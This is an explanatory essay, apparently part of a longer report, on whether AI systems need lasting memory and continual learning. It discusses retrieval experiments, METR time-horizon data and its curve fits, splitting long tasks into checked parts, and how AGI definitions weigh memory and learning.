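Lampinen and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. Retrieval gives the network more text, so they trained a network without retrieval on much larger batches, but this did not help on the codebooks or reversals. When they gave a network irrelevant documents instead of relevant ones, its advantage on reversals disappeared, so the benefit came from having relevant experience in context.

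### Why retrieval helps, and when it does not

Training changes the weights according to the task the network is doing at the time. If nobody asks who taught Aristotle, training does not adjust the weights to answer that question. A stored copy of the sentence does not depend on the original task. When the sentence returns to the context window, the network can apply any skill it has for working with text in context, including one nobody anticipated needing when it first read the sentence. In the notation above, retrieval turns x′ back into x, replacing the hard case with one the network can already solve.

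This argument for episodic memory differs from the one in complementary learning systems theory, which is that a separate store keeps new learning from overwriting old knowledge. The networks in these experiments had not forgotten anything, and the one that failed on the codebooks could still reproduce their definitions.

Retrieval works only if the network has learned to use what is in its context. In the reversal experiment, an eighth of the training documents contained a statement together with its reverse, which taught the network to look back at one to produce the other. When the experimenters removed these documents but kept retrieval, the network scored only about 12 per cent on unseen reversals. The corresponding score for the codebooks was about 6 per cent. An agent that learned the mazes one goal at a time also failed to reach new goals, even with retrieval, whereas one that pursued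 five goals in the same maze during each episode could do better by using what it had just seen.

The hierarchy of entities contained few clean examples of this kind, which probably explains why retrieval helped so little there. Large language models should have less trouble, since they already learn well in context after ordinary training. A model without that ability would gain little from a store of past events.

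### How far the experiments support a separate memory

The results depended heavily on the oracle, which selected the relevant experiences. A real agent would need software to find them, and how hard that is depends on the question. In the codebook test, the name of the codebook appears at the start, so a simple search would find its definition. A question about Aristotle at least contains his name. The engineer's question in November is harder, because it may share few words with the record of the March meeting. Retrieval may also need to be very selective. In the maze experiments, the agent that learned by imitation received only episodes from the same maze that involved the target object, and the experimenters found that the episodes also had to begin at or near the agent's current position. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately did not address the search problem, so their results show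 what retrieval could add if it worked.

The codebook result is also weaker evidence against learning in the weights than it first appears. The ordinary network could recite the definition and could use one given in its context. If it had been allowed to write out the definition before encoding the message, as current language models often do with intermediate steps, it might well have succeeded with no external store. Writing out steps helps less with reversals, because a model that has to name Aristotle's teacher cannot recite the sentence about Plato until it has produced Plato's name. It could go through a list of philosophers and recall whom each one taught, but that only works when there are few candidates.

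Developers can also close some of these gaps during training by having a model rewrite each document before training on it, so that the text states every fact in both directions and spells out some of the consequences. Several groups have improved models' performance on reversals and multi-step inferences this way. Rewriting takes more computation at the start but avoids the need to search later. Choosing what to add is difficult because, beyond simple reversals, many later uses of a document are hard to plan for. Lampinen and colleagues expect rewriting documents and searching them later to complement each other.

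Some models do combine facts from separate training documents. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on one set of documents saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another saying that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations may be enough to produce this result, since "Latent" leads to "Pangolin" and "Pangolin" to "German", and that success rates in such studies are usually low. Their own results with the hierarchy of entities support the first point. They add that the limits of what models can generalise from training are still unclear and may shift with more varied training data. They used small networks and artificial data, so their near-zero scores do not show how often a large model would fail on ordinary facts.

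They also use "episodic memory" broadly. The oracle returned a particular document or episode, which meets part of Pink and colleagues' definition. But most of the documents had no date, place or participants, and the reversal statements appeared several times in training with small variations. The experiments therefore test access to specific past material, but not whether a system can form a memory after one exposure or recall when and why something happened.

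### Separate functions, with or without separate parts

The amnesic patients and the networks have a similar weakness. Patients who learned the pairs of objects over 1,000 trials could not cope when the format changed, and networks that had learned thousands of facts through their weights could not answer questions about the same facts in reverse. The resemblance is suggestive but limited, because gradual learning is not always rigid. Patients transferred mirror tracing to new patterns, and networks generalise well from their weights in many other tests. Still, in both cases, access to the particular experience lets the learner use its content for a purpose they did not have at the time.

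Remembering an event and improving through practice are therefore different functions. H.M. got better at tracing without remembering the practice, while an agent that only stores its conversations has a record of events but doesn't improve through practice. This counts against the assumption that continual learning in the weights would automatically produce memory for events. A model could learn from years of work and keep all its skills, but still answer a question about a particular event as Jon did, by describing what usually happens.

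The two functions do not necessarily need separate parts. In the brain, damage to certain regions affects one function far more than the other, but researchers still disagree about how much those regions contribute to learning facts. In the DeepMind experiments on text, the network with retrieval was an ordinary transformer, and its episodic memory consisted of old documents that the experimenters had placed in its context window. A folder of notes could serve the same purpose if the agent reliably found the right note. The experiments therefore fit the case for notes and long contexts at least as well as they fit Shane Legg's expectation of a new architecture. Training on rewritten documents might instead let the network use the information from its weights, at least for uses that someone can foresee.

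## Would tasks that take years expose a gap?

H.M. could hold a number in mind for 15 minutes, so a short enough test would have missed his amnesia. A language model that cannot keep what it learns might similarly do well at any job that fits into one session. If so, its weakness should be clearer in longer jobs, and clearest in jobs that take people years.

### Frozen weights and long tasks

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, made this argument in a 2025 comment on METR's first results on task length. METR had found that the best models of the time completed almost all tasks that take people under 4 minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about 4 hours. Branwen suggested that a long task contains many critical steps, and that a model has some chance of getting each one wrong. A model with a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right will complete 82 per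 cent of tasks with 10 critical steps, but only 13 per cent of those with 100.

People do not seem to face the same limit. Someone who can't finish a task in 4 hours may well finish it in 48 or 96, so their success levels off or even rises with time. They learn during the task, and after many tries may get a step right almost every time that they failed at first. They can do this even when other work has interrupted them and their early attempts lie the equivalent of millions of tokens in the past. Branwen therefore doubted that attention over a context window could explain this learning.

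Branwen blamed the fixed weights, which GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 all had despite their large differences in ability. Newer models did better on long tasks only because developers had trained better networks. Nobody had achieved the same gains by giving GPT-2 a huge context window or more time to search. If reading something in context were a perfect substitute for training on it, there would be no reason to fine-tune. Branwen predicted that a model that kept training while it worked would decline more gradually on long tasks and level off at a higher success rate. An article on Branwen's website, *dynamic evaluation*, describes a form of test-time training from 2010 in which the model keeps training as it works.

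A METR researcher in the same discussion thought a plateau at hours or days was plausible, since models were not yet coherent over hundreds of steps. But models could learn a lot in context, with no clear limit. They were also getting better at changing course when an action didn't work. OpenAI's o1 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action only a sixth as often as an earlier version of GPT-4. The researcher expected to find out within a year or two whether progress would plateau at the scale of hours.

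Branwen's comparison is uneven because it compares people who get more time on one task with models that attempt different tasks of different lengths. A 48-hour task is usually harder than a 4-hour task, and a person might also fail it more often. Another participant in a later discussion doubted that continual learning was the relevant difference. People may recover from mistakes because they generalise better from a few examples, and a model without this ability might gain little from training on its own experience.

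### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out METR's method:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR times them. The length of the task is the typical time of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
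4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The exponent k sets how steeply success falls. When k is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success.

Counting only successful human attempts has a large effect on long tasks. If two people finish a task in 10 hours and three others give up, it counts as a 10-hour task, even though most people failed. METR's task lengths therefore can't confirm Branwen's claim that human success levels off with time.

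People also misread the horizon as the time a model can work unsupervised. A clarification that METR (2026) published notes that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. A system with a one-year horizon might therefore do a year's worth of programming in a few days.

### No plateau at the scale of hours

The table gives METR's estimates as several writers have reported them. METR has changed its set of tasks over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

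| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
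| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figures above 12 hours are very uncertain. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

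In November 2026, METR published a new version with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the figure of a working week for Astra and also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The answer to the METR researcher's question is that horizons passed through the range of hours without levelling off, even though the models' weights still stay fixed while they work. This is strong evidence against the idea that fixed weights would stop models at a few hours. It is weaker evidence against Branwen's claim about the shape of the curve, because Branwen expected each better-trained network to handle longer tasks before its performance fell off steeply.

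### Benchmark tasks and work inside a company

METR's tasks may make long work look easier than it is. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that software scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Lee points out that real workplace tasks are often connected and that their goals can change along the way. The software engineer had to take account of a decision her team had made eight months earlier. A self-contained task would state that decision in its instructions or leave it out.

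METR's human testers also start without knowledge of the particular project. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR recognised a specialist might finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times set its length. Much of that difference comes from what people learn on the job. In January the engineer would have taken about as long as METR's testers, but by November she would be much quicker. A benchmark on which everyone starts without knowledge of the project cannot measure that improvement.

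Naam, who writes about technology, compares the benchmark with AI companies' data on their own research work. He estimates that agents complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80 per cent of the time. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, so it depends partly on his judgement. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. That gap is still too large to ignore, but we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty comes from missing memory, since agents may also have failed because the work was messy or the goal was unclear.

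OpenAI's figures, which the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a model's training, but only 25 per cent of requests to write code for running models. So a task's length is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it.

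### From 16 hours to a year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times a 16-hour horizon. To estimate how often a model would complete a task that long, we have to extend its success curve far beyond the tasks in the suite, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the curve we choose.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest explanation in 2025. He suggested that METR's results fit a constant failure rate, meaning that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. A model's horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. We would expect this if long tasks consist of many parts and failing any part means failing the task.

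In later fits where the failure rate could change, it fell with task length. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long equipment lasts, can describe this. Its shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and less than 1 when the rate falls. With a shape of 0.5, a task four times as long has only twice the accumulated risk.

The formulas are:

- constant failure rate: success rate = 0.5^(t/h)
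- falling failure rate, with shape 0.5: success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^0.5)
- logistic curve, with k = 0.8: success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.8)

For a model with a 16-hour horizon, they give:

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 71% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 38% | 36% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 0.1% | 11% | 14% |
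| 2,000 hours (a working year) | About 2 in 10^38 | 0.04% | 2% |

The last two curves are almost the same up to a month, but at a year they differ by a factor of about 50. METR would need several hundred independent month-long tasks to tell them apart even at that length. Raising the steepness, k, from 0.8 to 1.15 cuts the logistic estimate for a year to 0.4 per cent. If we start from a 40-hour horizon, which is closer to the reported value for Astra, the three estimates for a year become about 9 in 10^16, 0.7 per cent and 4 per cent.

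The rising trend in horizons does not help us choose a curve either. *How to game the METR plot* recovers nearly the same trend using only each model's overall score and one fixed slope for every model. The essay also finds that a straight-line fit between success and the logarithm of task length looks good only for tasks under a minute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight line. Difficulty for models hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but it was close to the straight line outside this range. As a result, going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the relation bends there, it could also bend between a week and a year.

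OpenAI's data are a useful check because they come from real work. Its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take 4 to 8. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, so the second figure would have been about 21 per cent. The figures for March 2026 were 23 and 13 per cent, where a constant rate would have given 5. Both pairs correspond to a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.45, which supports a falling failure rate over this range, at least if tasks in the longer group take about twice as long on average.

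However, a falling failure rate does not show that the models learn as they work. Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of short tasks of one type and 10 per cent of another, and its failure rate within each type is constant. With equal numbers of each, it completes 50 per cent overall. If every task becomes twice as long, the success rates fall to 81 and 1 per cent, and the average falls to 41 per cent. The average declines slowly because the agent is good at some kinds of work and bad at others, which is also true of agents at OpenAI.

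### Giving people and agents more time on one task

A fairer test of Branwen's argument gives people and agents the same problem and measures how much each improves the result as they spend more money. METR did roughly this in July 2026 using the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper up to that budget, and the person is cheaper beyond it.

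METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time goes into ideas that don't work.

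Six models then started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the highest would pay for 22 hours of human work.

These results fit Branwen's picture, since additional spending on the agents produced less and less improvement while people could keep finding improvements, but they don't establish the cause. The record was already highly optimised, and the contest's maintainer found many of the agents' ideas unoriginal, so the agents may have run out of good ideas without forgetting anything. The cost of the human work is also very uncertain, and it is an average over many volunteers who built on one another's work. METR ran the test before Astra's release, and newer models might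 do better.

### Dividing a year into short tasks

Perhaps no system needs to succeed at a single 2,000-hour task. The engineer's year consists mostly of repairs that take her a few hours or days, and an organisation could give each repair to a fresh copy of a model. The largest example so far of dividing work this way is a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. About 50 agent workflows with one supervisor ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, which is far more than a person could write.

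A port is unusually easy to divide because the old program shows what each part of the new one should do, so an agent can check its own part without knowing the project's history. This port is also a single success, and the caution METR (2026) gives about reports of AI contributions to research applies here too: they favour successes, so they are hard to generalise from.

Dividing a long task helps only if someone finds the failures. Suppose we split a year of work into 125 parts of 16 hours, and an agent has an even chance of completing each one. Without any checks, the chance that all 125 are right is the same 2 in 10^38 as before. With a perfect checker, the agent can retry each failed part until it succeeds, and it will complete the whole year of work in about 250 attempts. The table shows what happens when the checker misses some failures, assuming that it never rejects good work and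 that one missed failure ruins the project.

| Share of failures the checker catches | Chance that all 125 parts are sound |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 in a million |
| 99% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% |

The numbers assume harsher conditions than ordinary work, because real projects can often survive a few hidden mistakes. But they show that a model with a modest horizon could get through a very long project if it could reliably recognise its own failures. Programs that automated tests can check are well suited to this, but work that needs judgement is less so. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November tests, its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that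 they still judge the quality of code, data and scientific writing better than its agents do.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier failures. This is reasonable if the agent failed because of a slip, in which case retrying can replace learning. But if it failed because it lacked knowledge it could get only by working on the project, new copies will keep failing in the same way unless they have a note about what went wrong, a longer context, or changed weights. Branwen's argument is strongest for failures caused by missing knowledge, but a success rate alone doesn't distinguish them from slips.

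Some parts of a job also depend on what happened during other parts. Whoever divides up the engineer's work in November has to know that the proposal to delete the old file format conflicts with a decision from March. A human supervisor can remember this, but then the system depends on human memory for part of the job. Otherwise the agents need a record of the decision and some reason to look at it.

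Work that would take a person a year is also different from work that depends on events spread over a year. The port of Bun might have taken people much longer than 11 days, but all the code was there at the start. In the engineer's job, the customer's needs, the team's decision and the later proposal arrive months apart, so even a very fast agent couldn't read the November proposal in March. A long time horizon shows that a model can do a large amount of connected work, but not that it can remember a detail through months of unrelated work. Tests that simulate a year of events are meant to include these long gaps between related events.

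### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in the 2025 discussion that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. He found it hard to imagine a system that could do almost any task that takes a professional 10 years but not one that takes 160, since the skills a person uses in the tenth year should also be enough for the eleventh. He also argued that if general intelligence means doing everything professionals can do, at least as well and however long it takes, then a system that has it must have an infinite horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so it would have to speed up. Kwa and colleagues also wrote that general intelligence would have an infinite horizon.

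Another participant objected that METR's definition does not work this way. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, after many skilled mathematicians had failed. If we set the length by his successful attempt, it is a seven-year task, but people cannot generally do it in seven years. The hardest ten-year tasks may be ones most people would never finish. A model that completed half of them might already do better than nearly everyone, even though its 50 per cent horizon was only ten years.

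The objection is sound, because Kokotajlo's definition compares a model with people, while METR's horizon measures success at a set of tasks. A finite horizon by METR's definition might be enough to match the best people. One participant became less convinced by the argument from definitions and more interested in whether going from 1 hour to 10 hours is harder than going from 1 year to 10 years. Nobody has data on that. But people do not need ten times as much memory for a ten-year project as for a one-year project, so the longer step might require little that is new.

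Vladimir Nesov interprets a finite horizon as a measure of how well context can replace learning. A worker who keeps learning can take on longer and longer projects, but a model with fixed weights can keep going only while its context and notes make up for what it hasn't learned. Its horizon is roughly the point where they no longer do. This interpretation is plausible for failures that come from missing knowledge. But horizons also rise when developers train a model to make fewer slips, without any change in how it uses context, so a horizon reflects both the model's reliability and how well its context replaces learning.

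In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project now requires a horizon of one year for an "automated coder", a system that could take over the programming at an AI company. It previously required three years. Going from a 40-hour horizon to one year requires between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, reaching one year would take about 20 months, and reaching three years would take about six months more.

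## Does general intelligence require either ability?

A system might complete a year's work by passing notes from one fresh copy of a model to the next, without any change to the model's weights. Whether it would count as generally intelligent depends on the definition, and published definitions differ greatly in how they treat memory and learning.

### Long-term memory as a tenth of the score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and capable as a well-educated adult's. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together across people. Most modern IQ tests follow this theory.

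The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 points: mathematics, literacy, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing, speed, working memory, long-term memory storage, and long-term memory retrieval. An AGI would score 100. Storage includes new learning, while retrieval covers how well a system recalls what it already knows, including whether it makes things up. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. Both got 4 points for retrieval and none for storage.

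| Part of storage | Points | Examples of what the system must do later |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | 4 | Name a face or voice; follow a user's style preferences unprompted; apply a cipher when given its name |
| Meaningful memory | 3 | Give the gist of a story or film; say whether a user mentioned one topic before or after another |
| Verbatim memory | 3 | Repeat a phone number or limerick exactly; list 10–20 words; redraw a diagram |

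The tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in a new one, usually after "48 hours' worth of experiences" and sometimes after a week's worth. A model therefore gets no credit for what it could do while the material was in its context window. It also cannot use external tools.

Only one of the 100 points is for remembering specific events and their circumstances. Learning from feedback also gets one point, for a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning and the test-taker must work out the new one from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 didn't get that point. No test measures improvement at a job over months. The software engineer's memory of the March meeting would earn her at most a point or so, and her faster repairs would earn nothing. The definition mainly requires a system to retain what someone has shown or told it.

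A score of 100 requires every point, including the one for events, but in practice people may accept a lower score. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. His essay with Laura Hiscott, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), argues that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. A system with 95 points would need at least half the points for storage, but it could do without the point for events.

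The essay *Continual Learning* goes too far in treating the zeros for storage as a reason to distrust any forecast because there is no trend to extrapolate. A test that awards points only for passing can't register progress below the pass mark. The zeros are also old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had already released a much better memory for ChatGPT.

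It is unclear whether that memory would earn any points. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of a banned tool. If a folder of notes is also an external tool, an agent that depends on one will score zero however much it can recall. If the folder is part of the agent, some agents may already deserve points. *Continual Learning* accepts that a model that mastered an external memory would have made real progress on storage, but argues that this would not be continual learning unless the model also learned from what it stored.

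Hendrycks and colleagues are less willing to give credit for workarounds. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is using a long context window in place of long-term storage, which they say is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest adding a module, such as an adapter, that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in. They are right about the computation, but the claim about days and weeks is harder to check, because agents can now do some tasks that take people a week but often finish them in hours.

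### Learning and memory as separate faculties

Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also has ten parts, but learning and memory are separate. The others are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Shane Legg, a co-author, expected in 2023 that a new architecture would solve episodic memory, but the framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it.

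Learning here means acquiring knowledge or skill, and memory means keeping it. A system that recalls old facts but doesn't take in a correction has failed to learn, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has failed to remember. A language model without notes takes in a new fact at once but loses it when the session ends, which is a failure of memory. Jon, the patient with developmental amnesia, learned facts slowly but kept them well, so his trouble with facts was mostly in learning. These two cases look alike in a single delayed test, so a tester has to check what was learned straight away and again after a delay.

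Burnell and colleagues propose three stages of evaluation:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private, vary their difficulty and format, and have an independent party audit both the tasks and the results.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
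3. For each faculty, they work out what share of these people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile covering ten faculties. A system below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real work, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. On this account, general intelligence requires both learning and memory, and strength in other faculties can't make up for lacking either.

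Episodic memory is less secure as a requirement, because it is only one of five parts of the memory faculty. The others are general knowledge, procedural memory, prospective memory (remembering to do something when the time comes) and the ability to discard outdated information. Testers still have to combine these into one score. Suppose they take a simple average and the median person scores 50 on every part. A model that scored 100 for general knowledge, 0 for episodic memory and 60 for each of the rest would average 56, beating the median person on memory despite remembering no events. Burnell and colleagues mention more sophisticated statistical methods, but any single score for memory could hide this gap.

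They also want testers to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and partly because people will use the whole system. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A system that searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge isn't showing what it remembers. They allow the choice of tools to vary from test to test, provided that people get the same ones.

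An agent with notes on the March meeting would then compete against people who also had notes. That is fair, but almost anyone can answer a question with good notes in front of them. The test would mostly measure how well the agent and the people keep and search notes, which matters at work but isn't what psychologists mean by remembering.

When DeepMind invited outside researchers to design tests for the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) listed the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation. These included learning but not memory.

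### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet made learning more central by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from anything it had met before. He did not think skill alone was good evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any single skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two systems become equally good at the engineer's repairs, one after 10 examples and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by his definition, other things being equal.

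Chollet's definition doesn't specify how long a skill has to last. A system that learns a skill from 10 practice repairs in each session and then forgets it looks efficient if we measure one session. Over 50 sessions, though, it needs 500 practice repairs to keep reaching the level that a system with lasting memory reached after 10. So the definition can favour lasting learning, but only if the tester measures over a long enough period.

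On this definition, memory for events counts only when it reduces the experience a system needs to learn a skill, as access to old documents did in DeepMind's experiments on latent learning. Recalling why the team kept a file format is not a skill, and a system that could not do it could still learn very efficiently.

Some definitions require even less. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes AGI as software that pursues goals by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the consultancy decided that learning within one run of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, was just enough for the lowest level of AGI, though it conceded that "the learning dies with the run". Forrester set its own thresholds, so the verdict is weak evidence about Astra, but it shows that a definition can require test-time learning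 without requiring the system to retain what it learns. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* instead discusses a definition based on performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks, under which memory matters to the extent that the chosen tasks depend on it.

### Adding up the scores

A definition can include memory and still count a system as generally intelligent without it, depending on how the scores are combined. For example, a system that scores 80 on nine abilities and 0 on memory has an ordinary average of 72, which looks like good all-round performance.

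A power mean can penalise the weak ability more heavily. We raise each score to a power p, average the results, and then undo the power:

power mean = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, we average the square roots to get 0.9 × 8.94 = 8.05, then square that to get 64.8. As p approaches 0, we get the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table shows what happens as the weak ability improves and the other nine stay at 80.

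| Score on the weak ability | Ordinary average | Power mean, p = 0.5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 64.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 51.6 |
| 30 | 75 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The geometric mean rises by more than 50 points when the weak ability goes from 0 to 1, but by only about 21 more when it goes from 1 to 30. It is very sensitive to whether a system has any of an ability at all, so a small measurement error changes the result most when the ability is near zero.

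*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages the power mean over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. GPT-5 scores 58 with the ordinary average, 50 at p = 0.5, and 24 over the whole range. (Hendrycks and colleagues report 57 for the ordinary average.) GPT-4 scores 27 with the ordinary average and 7 over the whole range. By this measure, a system with no long-term storage that was perfect at the other nine abilities would score under 40, instead of the 90 it would get from the ordinary average.

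Some of Fourati's numbers depend on his decision to replace zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula works for negative p. GPT-5 gets a geometric mean of 16 only because of this replacement. The mean would be 0 with a true zero, and about 10 with a replacement a hundred times smaller. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

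Fourati's main argument is that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. People who do well on one kind of mental test do tend to do well on others. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave all ten abilities equal weight because such patterns might not hold for AI, and GPT-5's profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, suggests they were right to be cautious. A better reason to penalize a severe weakness heavily is that some jobs are impossible without lasting memory, though the right penalty would then depend on the job.

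In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to testing a system only once. He compares general intelligence to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of traits because mechanisms such as reproduction keep the traits together. On this "homeostatic" view, a generally intelligent system needs both the abilities and whatever keeps them in place. He proposes retesting a system in clean sessions after 24 hours, 72 hours and 7 days to measure whether its pattern of strengths stays the same, how much it retains of what it was taught, and whether feedback reduces its errors. He combines the three scores with a geometric mean, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.54, while an ordinary average would give 0.67.

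For retention, Reynolds divides each delayed score by the score straight after teaching. If a system gets 80 per cent at first and then 72, 60 and 48 per cent, the ratios are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, and its retention score is 0.75. The retention score measures forgetting but not the effort of learning, so a slow learner like Jon could do well on it.

Reynolds also proposes weighting abilities by how much the others depend on them. He argues that a system unable to retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence, yet his sample weights give storage only 7 per cent, less than the 10 per cent weight he criticises. A system with no storage could still reach 93 on his weighted score, and only the separate retention measure would show that it can't retain anything. All his figures are illustrative, and he hasn't tested the scheme on any system.

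Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90 and no storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total. Publishing them is simpler than finding the right formula for the total, and it lets a reader who cares about a particular job see whether the missing ability matters for it.

### Normal intelligence without new memories

The amnesic patient H.M. had an above-average IQ decades after his operation, and Jon, who is also amnesic, has an IQ of 114. These scores suggest that intelligence doesn't require lasting memory, and if an IQ test measures general intelligence in people, it seems odd to demand more of a machine. But H.M. never lived independently after the operation, and a definition of AGI that he could satisfy would include systems unable to manage an ordinary life or hold most jobs.

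Both points are sound, because an IQ score and a definition of AGI serve different purposes. An IQ test compares people on tasks they finish in one sitting, using knowledge they already have, and H.M. had 27 years of normal learning to draw on. Testers can usually assume that a person will remember the day tomorrow, but they can't assume that an AI system has lasting memory, so a test of general ability has to check for it.

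H.M.'s dependence on others is weaker evidence about which ability a machine needs. He had epilepsy, and his amnesia affected facts as well as events. Jon, by contrast, learned a great deal with very little memory for events. Notes might also help an agent more than they would have helped H.M., because the agent's harness can load them automatically, while he would have had to remember that he had a notebook.

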